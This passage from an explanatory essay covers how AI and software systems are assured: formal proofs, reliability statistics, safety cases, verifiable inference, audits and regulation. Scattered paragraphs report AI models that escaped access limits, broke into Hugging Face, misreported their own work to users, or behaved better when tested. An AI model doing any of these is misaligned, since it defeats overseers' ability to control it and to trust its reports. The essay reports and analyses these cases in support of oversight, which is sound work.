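Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide drives in a lane 3.5 metres wide. It can be up to 0.85 metres from the centre of the lane before a wheel crosses the line. If engineers prove that the controller keeps the car within 0.5 metres of where the network places the centre, the contract is that the network's estimate must be within 0.35 metres of the true centre. Like the proof for the tank's monitor, this proof still holds after retraining if the new network meets the contract.

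Mitra's team offers a statistical guarantee, rather than a proof, that a network meets the contract. Whether it does depends on conditions such as fog, rain and glare, so the contract has to specify which of them it covers. At ten images a second, even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 allows one bad estimate every 100 seconds. A single bad estimate may not matter, because a car moves little in a tenth of a second, but a patch of glare can spoil dozens of images in a row.

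Mitra's team used this approach to prove the safety of lane-keeping systems for cars and landing systems for aircraft. In early 2024 the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the guarantees while landing a drone on an aircraft carrier, and Boeing planned to try them on an experimental aircraft later that year. Dragos Margineantu of Boeing said determining the uncertainty in their estimates would be one of the biggest challenges, since most errors come from things people wrongly think they know.

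This is a small version of what Dalrymple and colleagues want. It has a world model, a specification and a proof, and it separates out the part that nobody can prove and attaches a number to it. It succeeds because the specification is about distances. A contract for a medical adviser would have to limit how wrong the system could be about a patient, and then prove that errors of that size never lead to bad treatment, which would again require a model of the body.

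### What cheap proofs change

A year after the proposal appeared, Song and colleagues judged that formal methods could not yet support strong assurances about the most capable systems. The committee that planned the statement included three people who had worked on the proposal: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked, set up a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop the approach. ARIA's *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need to safely unlock transformative AI* (2024) cites foundations that include probabilistic model checking, which Arya and colleagues later used to check a robot's rules, and the annual competition for neural-network verifiers. Both support work on the verifier.

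Writing proofs is the part that has changed most since 2024. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that year that proofs about even simple software required a great deal of highly specialised work, and hoped that AI could take over much of it. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI systems to prove theorems as well as someone with a doctorate by 2026. Their forecast was either right or too cautious. Metz reports that in September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in less than a week. AI systems then wrote proofs about software that autumn. Clark Barrett, who contributed to the 2024 proposal, now runs a company that builds AI systems to verify software.

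Making proofs easier to produce also helps with world models, though indirectly. Engineers can use a more detailed model, even if it makes the proof a hundred times longer. They can also correct the model when it is wrong and have a new proof within days. Previously, they would have had to defend the old model because replacing it took years of work. However, AI doesn't remove the limits on verifying large neural networks, because it can't find a short proof where none exists.

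*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) lists what a formal proof depends on: a property, a model, assumptions, simplifications, and a match between the formal description and the system that people actually use. AI can draft most of these, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write world models as programs that people can read. But no program rejects faulty models of the world the way a proof checker rejects faulty proofs. If an AI system writes that a drug is harmless at a certain dose, the statement may be consistent with the rest of the model, and only experiments can show that it is false. Even a complete solution to the Navier–Stokes problem wouldn't let the tank's owner predict how hot the next inflow will be.

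Experiments have not become cheaper nearly as fast. By the 3/n rule, it takes about 157 million steps without an error to show from observation alone that the tank's equation is wrong in at most one step in 52 million. That is 300 years of operation for one tank, or one year for 300 identical tanks. A factory owner might be able to arrange the second. But a developer whose AI system is meant to act in a national economy has only one economy to observe, and the system's actions will change it.

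## What trust in such a system can rest on

People usually have to decide whether to use a system long before anyone has that much evidence about it. They go by how well it has worked so far, by its makers' argument that it is safe, or by the word of someone who has inspected it. How well these justify trusting the system depends partly on what it means to trust a machine.

### Trust and reliance

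The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). In her account, someone who trusts another person also counts on that person's goodwill and accepts the risk that it may be missing. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, for example, used his punctual daily walk as a clock. If he had overslept, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them, because they were relying only on his habits.

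On this view, the tank's owner can rely on the monitor but can't trust it, since it has no goodwill towards her. If she says she trusts the tank, she probably means she trusts the engineers. A language model can write that it cares about its users, but such sentences are poor evidence of goodwill because developers train models to write them.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 lectures *A Question of Trust* and in later work that people should stop trying to increase trust as such. The more a client trusts a dishonest accountant, the more she stands to lose. She needs an accountant who is trustworthy, which for O'Neill means competent, honest and reliable, and she needs evidence to judge whether an accountant meets that standard. A survey showing that 90 per cent of passengers trust a self-driving car would not be evidence that its brakes work.

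O'Neill's argument suggests judging any ground for trust by asking whether an untrustworthy system could have produced the same evidence. A bad product can have a good advertisement, so advertisements are very weak evidence, but a faulty program is very unlikely to have a machine-checked proof that it lacks that fault.

### Relying on a system that nobody understands

Some philosophers think people can have good reason to rely on a system without understanding it. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defend this view, which they call computational reliabilism, for computer simulations, whose calculations are too long for anyone to follow. They argue that a scientist may believe a simulation's result if the process that produced it gives correct results most of the time. The signs they list of such a process are verification and validation, stable results when the assumptions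 vary, a history of successes and failures, and expert judgement.

People already rely on many things without knowing how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain.

One difficulty is that whether a system is right "most of the time" depends on which cases are counted. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman raised this objection in 1998 to the older theory of knowledge that computational reliabilism builds on. Suppose the tank's controller chooses well in 99.9 per cent of all time steps but only 60 per cent of those when the liquid is above 88 °C. A decision at 88.3 °C belongs to both groups, and the theory has no rule for choosing between the two figures. Learned components make this a practical problem. McCoy, Min and Linzen, for example, trained copies of BERT that did about equally well on ordinary sentences but differed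 greatly on one particular kind.

A system's good record can also depend on humans making the decisions. Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) describe a project from the 1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. One model learned that asthma lowered the risk. This was true in the records, because hospitals had sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the prediction to send asthma patients home would have denied them the treatment that made the prediction correct.

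The researchers noticed this because they could read the model's rules. A neural network was more accurate, but they decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned the same thing, or something worse that nobody could see. Its record was real, but it came from cases where doctors made the decisions. In a 2021 paper with Karin Jongsma, Durán himself accepts that a reliable algorithm can justify a doctor's belief without settling what the doctor should do about it.

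### The operating record

Even when nothing changes, a record of failure-free operation supports only modest claims. Regulators expect failures that could destroy a large airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. To show this by the 3/n rule, a single unit would have to run without a failure for about 342,000 years, and a fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a century.

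Butler and Finelli made the classic version of this argument in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait more than a million years on average to see one failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

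Programs improve as engineers find and remove bugs, but rarer bugs take longer to appear. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement using data from an earlier experiment. In one program, six repairs had reduced the chance of failure per input from near certainty to less than 1 in 1,000, and each repair cut it to roughly a quarter of what it had been. If that trend continued, 23 repairs would make the program reliable enough for a flight computer that takes ten inputs a second, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

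Slow systems are easier to test because testers can run them faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. For one input a minute, as in a tank with one-minute steps, it is still about 1,900 years. Tests of the tank would also have to use a simulated one, so they would miss any error in the equation.

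In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked what a clean record should lead people to expect next. Suppose someone starts with no idea how often a system fails and treats every failure rate as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the probability that it survives a further s hours is

t/(t + s).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50 per cent, and the chance of another 10,000 is 9 per cent. Being 99 per cent sure of the next 1,000 hours takes 99,000 hours without a failure. Anyone far more confident than this must have had some other reason for confidence before the test began, and the test has added little to that confidence.

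Later writers disagree mainly about how much this matters. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, says that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, replies that engineers can measure reliability usefully in at least some cases, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Both can be right. A rate of one failure in 10,000 hours is good enough for many products, and ten machines can run the 30,000 hours of testing needed to support it in about four months. For flight software, regulators check how the manufacturer wrote, reviewed and tested it, and don't ask for a measured failure rate.

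Butler and Finelli add in a footnote that a system whose failure rate changes over time would need even more testing. An update makes the old record less useful even if it is probably harmless. Suppose a controller has run for 30,000 hours without a failure, and there is a 2 per cent chance that last night's update introduced a fault that causes a failure once every ten hours on average. That possibility alone adds an expected 0.02 × 0.1 failures per hour, or one every 500 hours, which is 20 times the rate that the old record supported. To rely on the record, the owner needs a separate reason to think that the update could not have done that much damage, such as a monitor that the update can't affect.

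Safety tests can miss failures that appear when a model is used in a new way. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on a single problem for a long time. During limited use by staff, it failed in ways that the existing pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests, added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. The earlier tests had used shorter tasks, which gave a model fewer opportunities to do something unwanted.

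A system's track record is least reliable as evidence when an adversary seeks out the cases where the system fails. Some AI systems could themselves be the adversary, if they recognise tests and behave better in them than in use. More tests of the same kind would then just add to a misleading record.

### An assurance case for the tank

When experience can't show whether a system is safe, engineers in several dangerous industries write an assurance case, or safety case, explaining why they think it is. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given setting. The argument begins with a claim, divides it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each.

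For the tank, the main claim could be that the liquid will exceed 90 °C less than once in 100 years. It rests on these sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The monitor never allows more power than (90.5 − m)/5, and turns the heater off when m is above 90.5 | Machine-checked proof of the monitor's code |
| This limit keeps the liquid at or below 90 °C while the assumptions hold | Proof of the invariant |
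| Nightly updates can't alter the monitor | The monitor runs on its own chip, and the controller can't write to its memory |
| The heater delivers no more power than the monitor allows | Test of the heater's switch at every service |
| The sensor is within 0.5 °C of the true temperature | Monthly comparison with a reference thermometer |
| The disturbance never exceeds 1 °C | A year of readings, one per minute, with none above 0.8 °C |

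The evidence in the last row is too weak to support the main claim. A year of clean readings covers 525,600 one-minute steps, so by the 3/n rule it shows only that larger disturbances occur in fewer than 3 out of 525,600 steps, or about three a year at most. The main claim allows only one per century, a rate about 300 times lower.

The engineers cannot collect readings for 300 years, but they can change the tank. If hot inflows are the only likely cause of a large disturbance, the engineers can fit a valve that shuts off any inflow above a certain temperature. With at most three hot inflows a year, a failure rate of one in 300 uses is acceptable, and about 900 tests without a failure would support a rate that low. Hot liquid might jam the valve, so the tests have to use hot liquid.

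The argument was useful here because someone looked for its weakest row. Nothing in the format forces anyone to do that.

### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, reported in 2009 that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left work unfinished on about 40 per cent of the hazards listed in it. The safety case also badly underestimated the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe, the probable cause of the fire.

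He thought the main reason was that nearly everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They wrote the safety case to document that confidence.

Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that this problem is built into the method, because people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and interpret unclear evidence in its favour. She proposed that engineers instead look for ways the system could cause an accident, and keep doing so throughout the system's life.

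Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases" and make them short enough for the people who run the equipment to read. Other supporters have added ways to record doubts. In Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby ask whoever writes the case to record every reason they can think of why a claim might be false, and to answer each one or openly accept the remaining risk. A related method, inspired by the philosopher Francis Bacon, counts doubts. Engineers who have answered three of five doubts report "three out of five" rather than a 60 per cent probability, because the two remaining doubts may be the serious ones.

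These changes help, but the same people still choose which doubts to list. Nobody who believed that 30 years of flying had proved the Nimrod safe would have worked hard on that list. A reviewer who gains nothing from approval is probably a better remedy than a new format, though a written argument at least gives the reviewer specific claims to challenge.

### Cases that change during operation

The tank's case also goes out of date as soon as one of its assumptions fails. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes connecting the argument to the running system. Some monitors check the assumptions, and others track a confidence score for each claim. If an assumption fails or a score drops below a threshold such as 0.95, the software marks the affected claim as reopened.

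For the tank, such a monitor could compare successive readings. With heater power u, the liquid can warm by at most 5u − 1 in one step, and the two sensor errors can add at most 1 °C to the difference. If the reading rises by more than 5u, at least one assumption is false. An assumption can also fail without causing such a rise, so a disturbance of 1.5 °C could go unnoticed.

After an update or a persistent alarm, the same design sorts the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. Each claim has an estimate of how much work new evidence would take. Software automatically repeats the proofs that take little work, and people review the ones that take a lot and those that matter most for safety.

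Abeywickrama and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that patrols a nuclear store. The robot slows down when radiation passes one limit, and stops and waits for retrieval when radiation passes a higher one. So far they have built only the part that runs before the robot starts. When a result from the model checker PRISM changes, their program rewrites the matching part of the argument, but engineers still have to link results from the other verification tool by hand.

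The parts that run during operation are still only planned. Someone would also have to decide in advance what the system should do while engineers re-examine a claim, because a hospital can't switch off a ventilator during that time.

### OpenAI's safety cases

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable AI systems should be able to explain why they think those systems are safe enough to develop or release. OpenAI went further after its own agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which the company calls an "aspirational north star".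 It concedes that such cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the measures such a case would describe. Developers should clean the training tasks so that cheating doesn't earn rewards, track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and use the models to attack the sandboxes that contain them. They should also keep records of what agents do in storage that nobody can edit, and have a live monitor that can pause a run before it does harm. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model by staff or the public.

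A case for the tank and a case for a training run differ most in their top claim. The tank's claim specifies a temperature and a rate, so a reader can calculate that the evidence is 300 times too weak. The training run's claim, "The model is sufficiently aligned to continue training", has no such number, so a reviewer can dispute it only by judgement.

The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls the guidelines a good list that would put the industry far ahead of where it is now, but doubts that completing it would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on a list of known risks, which was also the problem with the Nimrod. He would count any attempt by a model to do something forbidden as an incident, even if a safeguard stops it. The guidelines ask for recorded dissent and for approval by the research lead, the head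 of safety and the chief scientist. He would add the board and members of the technical staff, because those three all belong to one level of management.

Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. All these reviewers belong to OpenAI or its parent foundation. They know the models better than anyone else and may review them well, but outsiders still have to trust the company's account of the result.

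### Proving which model answered

Outsiders can't tell which model they are using. A company that sells access to one model could quietly send some requests to a cheaper one, and an attacker inside the server could alter the replies. Evaluators have the same problem, because the model that passed their tests may not be the one on sale.

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) explains how cryptography can settle this:

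1. The company publishes a commitment, a short code computed from all the model's learned numbers. In practice nobody can find different numbers that match it.
2. With each reply, the company sends a proof that the model behind the commitment produced that reply.
3. The user checks the proof against the commitment and learns nothing else about the model's numbers.

The user can check the model's work without repeating it, because checking a calculation can take much less computation than doing it. Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a simple example in the 1970s. Multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, takes a billion multiplications by the ordinary method. To check a claimed result C, the user picks a column r of 1,000 random numbers and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes only three million multiplications. If the arithmetic is done modulo a prime p and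 each random number is equally likely to be any of the p possible values, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p. Practical systems add cryptography so that the checker never sees the model's numbers.

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype it built with the Swiss university EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* describes tests with Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. Computing the commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 MB, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds.

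Producing the proofs is slow. One high-end chip handles about 110 tokens per second with proofs, while the same kind of chip handles roughly 72 times as many without them. At the heaviest load, the gap rose to about 94 times. A company is unlikely to accept this slowdown for every reply, but it could prove a random sample, provided that it can't tell in advance which replies a checker will pick. Proving one reply in 1,000 would add about 7 per cent to the computation required. By the 3/n rule, 300 valid proofs in a row would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the company had substituted fewer than 1 per cent of its replies.

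FlashProve has two verifiers, a fast one in C++ for everyday use and a slow one in Lean. The Lean proofs establish that the slow verifier accepts only statements that the protocol's main theorem covers. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof, which is good evidence that the fast one is correct but doesn't prove it. The team doesn't promise that the published paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, so someone has to compare them by hand. The program that writes the proofs hasn't been formally verified. If it has a bug, the verifier should still reject false proofs, but the bug could reveal something about the model's numbers that the company meant to keep secret.

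A valid proof shows which model produced an answer but doesn't show whether the answer is good. FlashProve can produce a valid proof even when the model gives a patient dangerous advice. Proofs are useful because they tie other evidence to a specific version of the model. An evaluator can publish test results for a particular commitment, and users can then confirm that they are getting the version she tested. If the model retrained every night, it would need a new commitment each time, and her results would no longer apply to it.

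### Auditors and evaluators

Someone outside the company still has to examine the model and report honestly on it. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require this every year. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, Senate Bill 315 applies mainly to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. From 2028 each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire an independent auditor to check its compliance.

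Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* sets out the law's definition of "catastrophic." The model must contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It must also do so in one of a few listed ways, such as helping to create a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Companies must report critical incidents to the state within 72 hours. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* adds that they have only 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer outside a controlled test to escape oversight, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

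The audit measures the company against its own framework, so a developer that promises little can comply easily. A more basic problem, according to Bramwell (2026) in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, is that the law calls for a profession that doesn't exist yet. Financial auditors have had more than a century to agree on what to check, and they still sometimes fail. In 2000, for example, Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning about as much from advising it as from auditing it.

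The federal arrangement is looser. The Associated Press reported that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had proposed earlier that month that independent evaluators work inside AI companies to inspect them more closely. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea, but nobody had yet agreed on basic standards for the evaluations. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to accepting such evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

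| Arrangement | Who checks | What they check | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Independent auditor hired by the developer | Compliance with the developer's own framework | The state's attorney general can sue |
| White House accord | External auditor and a committee of the board | The company's internal controls | No legal penalty |
| Embedded evaluators | Independent evaluators inside the company | No agreed standards yet | Whatever the company has accepted |

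Access probably matters more than the auditor's title. OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. An auditor who read only the company's framework would have learned that OpenAI tests for deception. One who saw the test results would have known that the model did badly, and one who could run the model might have found a problem that the tests missed. A yearly audit may also describe models that the company has already replaced, since less than a month passed between the release of GPT-6 Astra and the decision to withdraw its successor. An evaluator who works on site can object during training, but she depends on the company for her desk and her access, and may find it harder to write a damaging report.

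The penalties are small for companies of this size. Mondaq's *Illinois SB 315* puts the maximum at $3 million per violation, which is at most 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for any company that has to hire an auditor. Publishing the summaries may hurt more, since customers and insurers can read them.

So far, the strongest responses to failures have come from the companies themselves. In September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training bypassed the limits on its internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It also built a control system that can stop a research run from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. Both steps cost more than an Illinois fine probably would, but OpenAI took them voluntarily and could decide differently next time.

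OpenAI gives that cost as a reason for common rules. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes the company's proposal of 30 November that developers should demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass agreed levels of capability. The first level would depend on whether the developer can reliably monitor the model. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would play.

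The proposed measure is perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and equals e^L, where L is the average loss per token. A model that gives each correct next token a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI has published how its models' scores changed over time, but InfoCom reports that the scores come from the company's internal code and that outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

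A cryptographic proof like FlashProve's could in principle certify a model's perplexity score on an agreed text without revealing the model, because perplexity depends on the same next-token probabilities that the model uses to write a reply. Regulators would still have to decide which score is too dangerous, and a company could train a model that it never submitted for a score.
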